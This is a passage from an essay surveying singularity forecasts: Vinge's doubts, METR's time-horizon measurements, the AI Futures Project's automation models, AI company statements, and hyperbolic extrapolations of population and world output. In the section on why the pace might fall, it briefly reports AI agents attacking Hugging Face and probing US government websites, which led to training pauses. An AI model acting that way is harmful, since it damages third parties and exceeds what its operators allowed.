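The series also requires every part of the work to speed up. Suppose building equipment takes three months of the first two years, and faster thinking cannot shorten that time. The doublings then take 24, 13.5, 8.25 months and so on, but never less than three months. Speed therefore never becomes infinite, though it still rises a thousandfold in about six years.

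A third possible weakness is the step from faster computers to more capable ones. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, points out that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. However, a lead of 100 rating points always means an expected win rate of 64 per cent, so each 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. A straight line in ratings is therefore exponential growth in those odds. Chess is better evidence that the apparent size of the gains depends on the scale used to measure them than that the gains are small.

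Eugene Leitl (1996) disputed the starting trend, telling Yudkowsky on the same list that computing had already entered a "saturation zone". He was too early, since price-performance kept doubling roughly every year from 2005 to 2020.

Yudkowsky (1998) did not defend the series as a forecast. He replied to Hanson that it illustrated positive feedback and "does not describe a plausible situation", because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still expected an explosion, partly because the series counts only speed, not better thinking. He gave a different reason for his confidence that it would happen: "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

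### Vinge's own doubts

In the 1998 debate, Vinge ranked the possible outcomes by probability. The most likely was a very hard takeoff from networks of small devices. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. He ranked this above intelligence amplification, which he had called the easier road five years earlier.

In 2003 Vinge still considered his window reasonable, but wrote that his 1993 essay had missed the strongest argument against a singularity: even with enough raw hardware, people might be unable to organise the parts into something superhuman. He expressed this as a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint" to Moore's law, in which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. This rule alone would not stop acceleration. If research speed followed it and each doubling of hardware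 power took the same amount of work, each doubling would still take less time than the last, although research speed would never become infinite.

Vinge (2005) told programmers at the USENIX conference not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", although he had based his own date for the singularity on a hardware trend. He offered four scenarios instead. Hardware growth collapses in one, levels off in another, and continues long enough to produce a singularity in a third. In the fourth, governments use computers for near-total law enforcement. That September, in his Accelerating Change talk, he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" but still the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

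Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, explained how software failures could also stop hardware progress. In his scenario, ambitious software projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers then stop paying for faster chips they can't use, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails before reaching any physical limit. Research that needs better computers stagnates. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams" and described three possible long-term futures after it: a return to nuclear confrontation, a peaceful golden age, and repeated cycles of disaster and recovery. He found the cycles much more plausible than the golden age.

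The early symptoms have not appeared so far. Spending on AI chips rose steeply in 2025, so customers clearly want faster hardware. In 2003 Vinge also suggested watching large software projects and the use of biological models in massively parallel systems. Researchers now train neural networks on such systems instead of programming every step, which is close to the "teaching" of machines that he feared they would never master. His main doubt looks weaker than when he raised it, but the same methods may still not lead to superhuman intelligence by 2030.

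### What would count as a miss

Vinge (2010) repeated the 2005–2030 schedule and defined the event more clearly as people creating, or becoming, creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". By this definition, his prediction will have failed if, at the end of 2030, unaided people still do some kind of intellectual or creative work better than any machine or enhanced person. The test is demanding because a system that outdid all mathematicians but wrote worse novels than the best novelists would not pass.

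The 1993 wording, "greater-than-human intelligence", can be interpreted more broadly. Sullivan argued that companies already produce things no single mind can grasp, and Vinge recalled a man at a 1982 AI conference who thought the network version had happened centuries ago. If companies or networks of people count, the forecast could not have failed. A fair judge should therefore exclude the kinds of group that already existed in 1993.

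The speed of change after a superhuman system arrives needs a separate test. If one arrived in 2029 and the world then changed slowly, Vinge would be right about the date but wrong about the runaway change. If machines were doing all AI research by 2030 but still fell short of people in other fields, his prediction would have failed by his own definition, even though many people would say that an intelligence explosion had begun.

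Vinge said only that he would be surprised if the singularity came after 2030, so missing that date would not show how wrong he was. Arrival in 2032 would be a small error for a forecast made in 1993. In his 2007 talk, he imagined a much longer delay, with ageing enthusiasts wandering around in 2040 and asking where the singularity was. The reason for a delay would also matter. A war or a halt in chip production would end the hardware trend his argument started from. If hardware kept getting faster and the singularity still had not arrived, that would suggest the software problem was as hard as he had feared.

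## The present case for an explosion within a few years

Vinge's main doubt was whether people could ever write the software for a superhuman mind. Several forecasters now expect AI systems to take over that work, along with the rest of AI research, between about 2027 and 2032. They point out that the length of the software tasks the best AI models can complete has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments, so if the trend lasts a few more years, AI companies may stop needing human programmers, and later human researchers. Each generation of AI would then speed up the development of the next.

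The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, publishes the most detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion within a few years. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which companies automate coding at the start of 2027 and have superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo told the legal and policy outlet Lawfare that automated research in the scenario causes "an intelligence explosion or the singularity". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, a proposal that early dates make more urgent.

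### How METR measures time horizons

The trend comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person, so the horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work alone.

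METR pays experts to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next stage, in which METR runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

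P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The same curve also gives an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter. If k is 1, it is a quarter of h.

The curve smooths over large differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

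METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January with 228 tasks instead of 170:

| Model | Release | 50 per cent horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
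| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

Two months later METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the time horizons of recent models. The correction lowered them by up to 20 per cent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The Decoder reported an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May.

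That is also about the limit of what the method can currently measure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the best models now complete most of its tasks. In January, only 31 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less give up measuring horizons by 2027, because each doubling of the horizon requires longer tasks, which are more expensive to test on people.

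The estimated growth rate depends on which models and tasks are included. The horizon doubled every 196 days in a fit starting in 2019, every 131 days in one starting in 2023, and every 89 days in one starting in 2024. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89. The newer set gives faster growth partly because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent.

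### From a horizon to a date

Suppose AI can replace programmers once its 50 per cent horizon reaches some target. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in late November 2025, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target/320 minutes). A working year of 2,000 hours is 375 times as long as 320 minutes, so it takes about 8.6 doublings. The slowest and fastest of METR's trends then give these dates:

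| Target horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | February 2027 | July 2028 |
| One working year | December 2027 | July 2030 |
| One hundred working years | August 2029 | January 2034 |

If the target is a time horizon of one working year, the choice of trend moves the date by two and a half years. The choice of target matters at least as much, and nobody knows which target is right. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he was unsure whether a one-month horizon at 80 per cent reliability would be enough or whether a hundred-year horizon would be needed. Requiring 80 per cent reliability would also make every date in the table later.

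The 2026 measurements fit the faster trend better. That trend reaches 16 hours in mid-April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, while the slower trend reaches 16 hours in October. But the starting value is very uncertain. If Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 12 hours, near the top of its interval, even the slower trend would have reached 16 hours by February. The newer models make the slower trend's 196-day doubling time less likely, but two or three models can't rule it out.

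A horizon of a year would also be weaker evidence than it seems that AI could do a programmer's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks. Its estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also closer to a new hire's times than to those of someone who already knows the project.

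### The AI Futures Project's model

*AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same extrapolation but lets the growth rate change. Growth in computing power and research staff may slow as companies run into limits on chips, money and energy. But AI already speeds up some research and will probably speed up more as it improves.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A forecaster picks the horizon that would be long enough to automate coding. The model converts that horizon into a required amount of effective compute and simulates when the leading company will reach that amount. This milestone, the "automated coder", is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

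Even with an automated coder, somebody still has to choose the experiments and interpret them. The model treats this skill, "research taste", separately. In the model, people are no longer needed in AI research once an AI matches the best human researcher at this skill. Such a system is called a superhuman AI researcher. The last stage runs from there to superintelligence, and its length depends on whether research feedback can sustain itself. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected it to take about one year to get from an automated coder to superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two.

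In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the 80 per cent horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by a little over six months.

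In the next revision, August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe their new forecasts as slightly shorter. Halstead, giving his own forecasts for the first time, put the chance of an automated coder at 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. In a discussion of the update, a reader calculated that Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away, which puts it before early 2029. The AI Futures Project had published no newer update by 24 November 2026.

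The August forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. It was unclear whether the earlier ones did. The project's documentation implied that they allowed for slowdowns, such as those caused by governments, but some forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Some of the change between April and August may therefore come from the clearer question. Anyone who expects governments or companies to slow AI down would expect later dates than the August forecasts give.

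These forecasts have also shifted substantially in both directions. The December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor, mostly because its authors had corrected how they modelled the effect of AI on research. The April revision then moved the date about a year and a half earlier. The ranges around the medians are also very wide. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after 2085.

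Much of the uncertainty comes from whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially with effective compute. Kokotajlo expects it to, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. When he assumed plain exponential growth instead, in December 2025, his date for an automated coder became five years later, 2034. With a four-month doubling time, plain exponential growth gave 2030. METR's Thomas Kwa found that varying this one parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

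### Forecasts without time horizons

Partly for this reason, Lifland and colleagues now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In their simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

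The result is less sensitive to its inputs than the horizon method's. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 found an average uplift of 4, and starting from that value gives September 2027. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value because it was the low end of what a METR study found. Starting there gives spring 2030.

The doubling time is harder to estimate, because nobody has measured uplift in the same way for long. Anthropic's staff surveys show a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would be a doubling about every two months. But the first number is a median among heavy users of its coding tool, Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's first controlled trial, which used early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI.

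A third method uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for each method, which weakens the agreement as evidence. They admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views, and Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his own values.

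Kwa built an independent check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters where the AI Futures model has 33, and does not use time horizons at all. Its central equation is

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of human researchers, C is the available computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so their effective number is L/(1 − f), which is double L when AI does half the tasks and a hundred times L when it does 99 per cent. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing help, and β sets how much harder each improvement is than the last. As C times S grows, f rises along an S-curve but never quite reaches 1.

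The median date for 99 per cent automation in Kwa's model is 2032. He made the model's progress slower by assuming that automation is never complete, that AI has no superhuman research taste, and that capabilities don't grow faster than exponentially without faster growth in inputs. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. His own model gave a later date only when he assumed both that automation is slow and that software improvements get harder quickly.

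This is probably the best argument for a date in the early 2030s, because it doesn't rely on the most disputed assumptions of the AI Futures model. It still depends on computing power continuing to grow, since most of the growth in Kwa's model comes from more computing. His ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so a hundredfold rise in effective labour increases research output only about 1.6 to 5 times. His parameters are educated guesses. He spent about 15 hours on the model and doubts that anyone can test it on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

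### What AI companies say

Some people at AI companies expect automation sooner than the AI Futures Project does. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May 2026. This is a harder milestone than an automated coder because it includes choosing the research. Clark's median still falls in 2028, the same year as Kokotajlo's April median for an automated coder.

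In his newsletter, Clark also writes that the early stages of the singularity have already begun. He defines it as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. His example is an automated system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem in quantum computing theory. People had to make sense of the proof afterwards. But specialists have long produced results faster than any one person could absorb them, so this definition makes it hard to say when the singularity began.

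OpenAI has set a target instead of giving a probability, and companies often miss ambitious targets. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an "internal goal" and acknowledged that the company might fail, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. OpenAI repeated the date in *Research acceleration* in September 2026.

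The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic had earlier predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, put the chance of this at about 6 per cent.

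Clark, Altman and Amodei lead companies that sell AI and need large investments to build it, and a belief that AI will soon do most research helps them raise money. Amodei's proposal fits this motive less well, since slower progress would hurt Anthropic too, though less if competitors also slowed down. Company staff can see unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI already does, so their statements are useful evidence about the present but much weaker evidence about 2028.

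### How AI 2027 has compared with events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the numerical predictions they had made in *AI 2027* with what happened. They found that progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, with different ways of averaging giving 58 to 66 per cent.

The scenario's predictions had mixed results. It predicted that AI would solve 85 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The authors judged the speed-up of AI research to be well behind their forecast, mainly because they now think it was lower in early 2025 than they had assumed. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace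 of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

They estimated new dates by applying the slower pace to the rest of the scenario. The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

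In August 2026 the estimated pace rose to between 70 and 90 per cent. Kokotajlo used 75 per cent, which would mean an automated coder arrives in mid-2027. At 60 per cent, it would arrive in early 2028. However, the later grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that the earlier one had included, among them the SWE-bench prediction, which had gone badly, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from that omission. The method also assumes that events will keep following the scenario's order. By August one part already looked wrong, because China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort.

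### Why the pace might fall

The fast growth since 2024 may have a temporary cause. AI companies began to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. They started from a small base, so they could increase this spending much faster than their total computing budgets. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Kokotajlo thought in December 2025 that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The models of early 2026 showed no sign of one, and METR's tasks can't show clearly what has happened since.

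Data could also become a constraint. The AI Futures model assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms, and Lifland lengthens his forecast a little in case they don't. Halstead suggests that coding may speed up less than expected if AI gets better at technical work faster than it becomes trustworthy, because people would still have to check what it does.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites, and would resume only when it was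 confident in additional safeguards.

A two-week pause hardly affects a forecast for 2028, but longer pauses would, and they may become more common if more capable models cause more serious incidents. The resulting delay might be shorter than the pause, since companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods during it. Kokotajlo suspects that if an automated coder arrives later, the takeoff after it will be faster, because so much computing power will have accumulated by then.

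## Dates read off the long-run growth of population and the economy

The forecasts so far all depend on how quickly computers or AI systems improve. Other forecasters reach dates between 2026 and the 2070s without modelling AI. They find that world population or economic output has grown faster than exponentially over centuries, fit a curve to that record, and calculate when the curve becomes infinite.

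### The population hyperbola of 1960

The best-known of these dates, Friday 13 November 2026, passed last month. It comes from *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve becomes infinite on that date.

In most species crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The paper argues that people differ because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so its growth rate may rise with its size. This assumption leads to the formula

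N = K/τ^k

where N is world population and τ is the number of years left until the blow-up date. The fit gave a K of 1.79 × 10^11, a k of 0.990 and a blow-up date of 2026.87, with an error of 5.5 years either way. In the notation of the hyperbolic law, b is 1/k, or about 1.01. With k so close to 1, population doubles each time the remaining time halves.

The exact day, 0.87 of the way through the year, was a joke because it was also von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. The year was a more serious estimate. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that Charlemagne, with the population data of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The shrinking errors show only that later data fit the same curve more closely, not that population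 would stay on it.

For three decades it did, more or less. The table compares the formula with the years in which population reached each billion, as Johansen and Sornette list them, and with the World Bank figure for 2023 that Yakovenko uses:

| Year | Population on the 1960 curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
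| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6 billion |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion |

Population was ahead of the curve for most of this time. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom the Greek news site iefimerida quotes in *Τελειώνει ο κόσμος στις 13 Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026), says population fell behind the curve in about 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead in 1994. They probably used slightly different population figures.

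The slowdown appeared much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968. The curve requires a rate of 0.99/τ, which passes 2.1 per cent in late 1979. So by 1980 at the latest, population was growing too slowly to stay on the curve, although its existing lead hid this for more than a decade. The slowdown also delays the blow-up date given by the 1/(b·g) rule. With b at 1.01, the rule gives 2015 from the 1968 growth rate and 2119 from the 2020 rate of about 1 per cent.

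The world now has about 8.3 billion people, and the United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in 2084, according to the Polish site GeekWeek's *Data końca świata 2026* (2026). Von Foerster and his co-authors wanted governments to hold population steady and estimated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. MacEachern says the birth rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level. Population is still growing, so death rates must have fallen too.

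The forecast failed because its mechanism stopped working. People continued to communicate and invent, but as they became richer they had fewer children.

### Refits of the curve

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N against time, where N is world population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the blow-up date. The line is straight only from the eighteenth century to about 2000, and extending it gives a blow-up date of 2030. A slower curve fits the data before 1700 and gives a date of 3130. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, so a forecaster with only the earlier data would have missed it and predicted a date 1,100 years later.

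After 2000 the plotted points bend away from zero. Yakovenko replaces the straight line with

1/N = √((2030 − t)² + 32²)/C

where t is the year and C is 2.63 × 10^11. Long before 2030 this is almost the same as the hyperbola. In 2030 population stops growing, at C/32, or about 8.2 billion, and then declines. He thus reads the old blow-up date as the date of a population peak.

The formula fits the curve since 2000 well, but it is symmetrical around the blow-up date, so the peak has to come in 2030 even if population could equally well level off decades later. GeekWeek's figure of 8.3 billion is already above the predicted maximum. Population estimates differ slightly, and the World Bank's, which Yakovenko uses, tend to be lower than the UN's, but a peak by 2030 still looks unlikely.

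Johansen and Sornette had also looked for the blow-up in economic data. They used world population and output over two thousand years, the Dow Jones stock index from 1790, the S&P index from 1871 and several regional indices from 1920. Their headline date of 2052, give or take ten years, comes mainly from population and the Dow. For output, they tried blow-up dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060, and all three fit the data reasonably well, so the output data support the general shape of the curve more than any particular year.

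A simple power law gave later dates of 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P. Johansen and Sornette then added oscillations that get faster as the blow-up approaches, with each cycle a little over a third as long as the last. This moved the best-fit date to 2056 for population and 2053 for the Dow. The ten-year margin comes from refitting the population data with points added or removed. Seven of the eight versions agreed, and the data in the other one ended in 1970.

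Adding the oscillations makes the formula fit population about four times as closely, but it also adds three adjustable numbers, and the population series has few points. The same formula gave a second solution for population, with a date of 2079. For the Dow, they rejected most of the fits because the parameters were outside ranges they considered plausible from earlier work on stock market crashes. These choices make the narrow margin less convincing. Yakovenko also notes that their fits to population with dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 gave exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, so a small change in the exponent can offset a twenty-year change in the date.

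The matching dates describe different kinds of singularity. The number of people becomes infinite in 2056 on the population curve, while the Dow reaches a finite level in 2053 and only its growth rate becomes infinite. The Dow fit also gave nearer-term forecasts of 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 40,000 in May 2024, about four years late.

### Dates from lists of milestones

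Some writers use a list of turning points, such as the origin of life, the first mammals, farming and the computer, instead of population and output. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled about twenty of them and found that the gaps between them shrink by a roughly constant factor, so the milestones converge on a particular date, as the doublings do in Yudkowsky's halving series. Panov put that date at about 2004. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian social scientist, later fitted a hyperbola to the rate at which the milestones occur. In a 2018 article in the *Journal of Big History*, he got 2027 from Panov's list and 2029 from a list compiled by Theodore Modis and used by Kurzweil. Korotayev expects the acceleration to give way to a slowdown around then.

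The main objection is that people choose the milestones by hand. If each gap between milestones is half as long as the one before, all the future gaps add up to the length of the most recent one. A list whose last two entries are 1950 and 1990 therefore puts the singularity in 2030. If the author replaces 1990 with the smartphone in 2007, the date moves to 2064. A fit to the whole list would move less, but events from millions of years ago can't fix a date to within a few decades, so the result still depends mostly on the recent entries.

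The recent entries are the hardest to choose, because nobody knows which inventions will look like turning points in a thousand years. Panov's and Modis's lists share a weakness with the fifteen lists Kurzweil combined. They divide the recent past more finely than the distant past, so the agreement between them is only a weak check. Panov's date was close to the year he published it.

### Roodman's model of world output

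David Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the most careful forecast of this kind. His 2020 paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He used output rather than population because he thought it better measured a society's capacity to innovate.

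The early figures are rough. For 10,000 BCE he multiplies 4 million people by $400 each, an estimate of subsistence income in 1990 dollars, to get $1.6 billion. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so for most of the period the output series mainly reflects population. It overlaps heavily with the evidence that von Foerster and his co-authors used.

Informally, the model is

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + ε

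where y is world output. The term s·y^B is the part of growth that rises with the size of the economy, and B is the same exponent as b in the hyperbolic law. The constant δ covers steady losses or gains, such as equipment wearing out, and ε is a random shock. Shocks have lasting effects in this model. A plague that shrinks output also lowers the growth that follows, so it can delay later inventions by centuries.

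Roodman makes this exact with stochastic calculus, the mathematics that economists use to price stock options. It lets him calculate the probability of any level of output at any later date, even though his data points are unevenly spaced, with the first two 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. His best estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold.

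When the model starts from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 2031 to 2063. In a simplified version without the random shocks, output is $500 trillion in 2037, about seven times its 2019 level, and more than $30 quadrillion at the start of 2046. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, but this is not a realistic estimate because it assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct.

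The paper came out as a preprint in May 2026, but this version is dated June 2020 and still starts from output in 2019, so 2047 is the original forecast rather than an update.

In Roodman's model, the explosion could easily have come at a different time. When he started his simulations in 10,000 BCE instead of 2019, the median date of the explosion was 1527. In one run it came before 3000 BCE, and in others it had not come by 5000 CE. Starting from the actual size of the economy in 2019 removes most of this spread.

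To test the fit, Roodman estimated the model from the data up to a given year and checked at what percentile of its predictions the next observation fell. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no pattern over time. The model does fairly well for most of history. But output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from data up to 1700, and the observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 all fell at low percentiles.

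Runs of errors in the same direction are a problem for the forecast because the model treats shocks as independent, which implies that a slow period is mostly bad luck that won't continue. If growth shifts to a different pattern for a century or more at a time, as it seems to have done during the Industrial Revolution, the uncertainty is much wider than 16 years. Adding more slow years to the data also moves the date later.

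### Why output might explode at all

Roodman's curve has an economic argument behind it. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4 units. Investment in each input then quadruples to 4 units, which raises each input from 2 units to 6 and output to 36. A third generation brings each input to 42 units and output to 1,764. Output grows 4-fold in the first generation, 9-fold in the second and 49-fold in the third.

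This acceleration occurs only if technology responds to investment. In the economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model, and growth settles to a steady pace. Roodman objects that this assumes steady growth from the start, since richer societies spend more on research. He finds that if every input depends on output, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy tends either to explode or to decay.

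A common reply is that new ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman represents this with a number that is negative when each advance makes the next one harder. In his example, a constant level of output remains unstable unless this number is below −9, and judging by US data it is about −3. The growing difficulty of finding ideas may therefore not be enough to prevent an explosion, because a larger economy can put more resources into the search.

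The link from output to people is weaker. For most of history, more food meant more surviving children, who grew up to produce more food and more ideas. That feedback ended when richer families began to have fewer children. Output can still buy research equipment and education, but it no longer increases the number of researchers by increasing the number of surviving children. AI could restore the feedback if money could buy more artificial researchers. Roodman's model may then be a useful guide to how growth would accelerate, but it can't be used to predict when AI will reach that point, because his date assumes that the old feedback is still operating.

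### The date with observed growth

Roodman's model calculates growth from the level of output, not from recent growth rates. Output is now far higher than in the past, so the model predicts very fast growth. By the 1/(b·g) rule, with b at 0.55, a blow-up in 2047, 28 years after 2019, would require output to have been growing at about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. By Roodman's own figures, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.65 per cent a year.

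Keeping his exponent but changing the growth rate gives these dates:

| Growth rate in 2019 | Wait | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 per cent (what a 2047 date requires) | 28 years | 2047 |
| 3.65 per cent (average for 2000–2019) | 50 years | 2069 |
| 3 per cent | 61 years | 2080 |
| 2.5 per cent | 73 years | 2092 |
| 2 per cent | 91 years | 2110 |

Using the observed average makes the date 22 years later, just outside Roodman's 95 per cent range. The exponent, b, matters less. If it is two standard errors higher or lower, growth of 3.65 per cent puts the blow-up in 2061 or 2080. The rule leaves out shocks and depreciation, so these dates are approximate.

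The later dates are better if the slow growth since 1990 reflects a lasting change, though 2047 may be closer if it is a temporary dip. But even the later dates assume that growth will soon start to accelerate again, and the richest countries have shown little sign of that. US output per person has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, without much acceleration. If growth continues at a steady rate like this, it is exponential and there is no blow-up date.

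Charles Jones proposed that economic growth is steady because steady population growth keeps the number of people who could have new ideas rising at a constant rate. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while economic growth per person hardly changed. He is right that this leaves steady growth without a simple explanation, but an unexplained trend can still continue for a long time.

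### Hanson's growth modes

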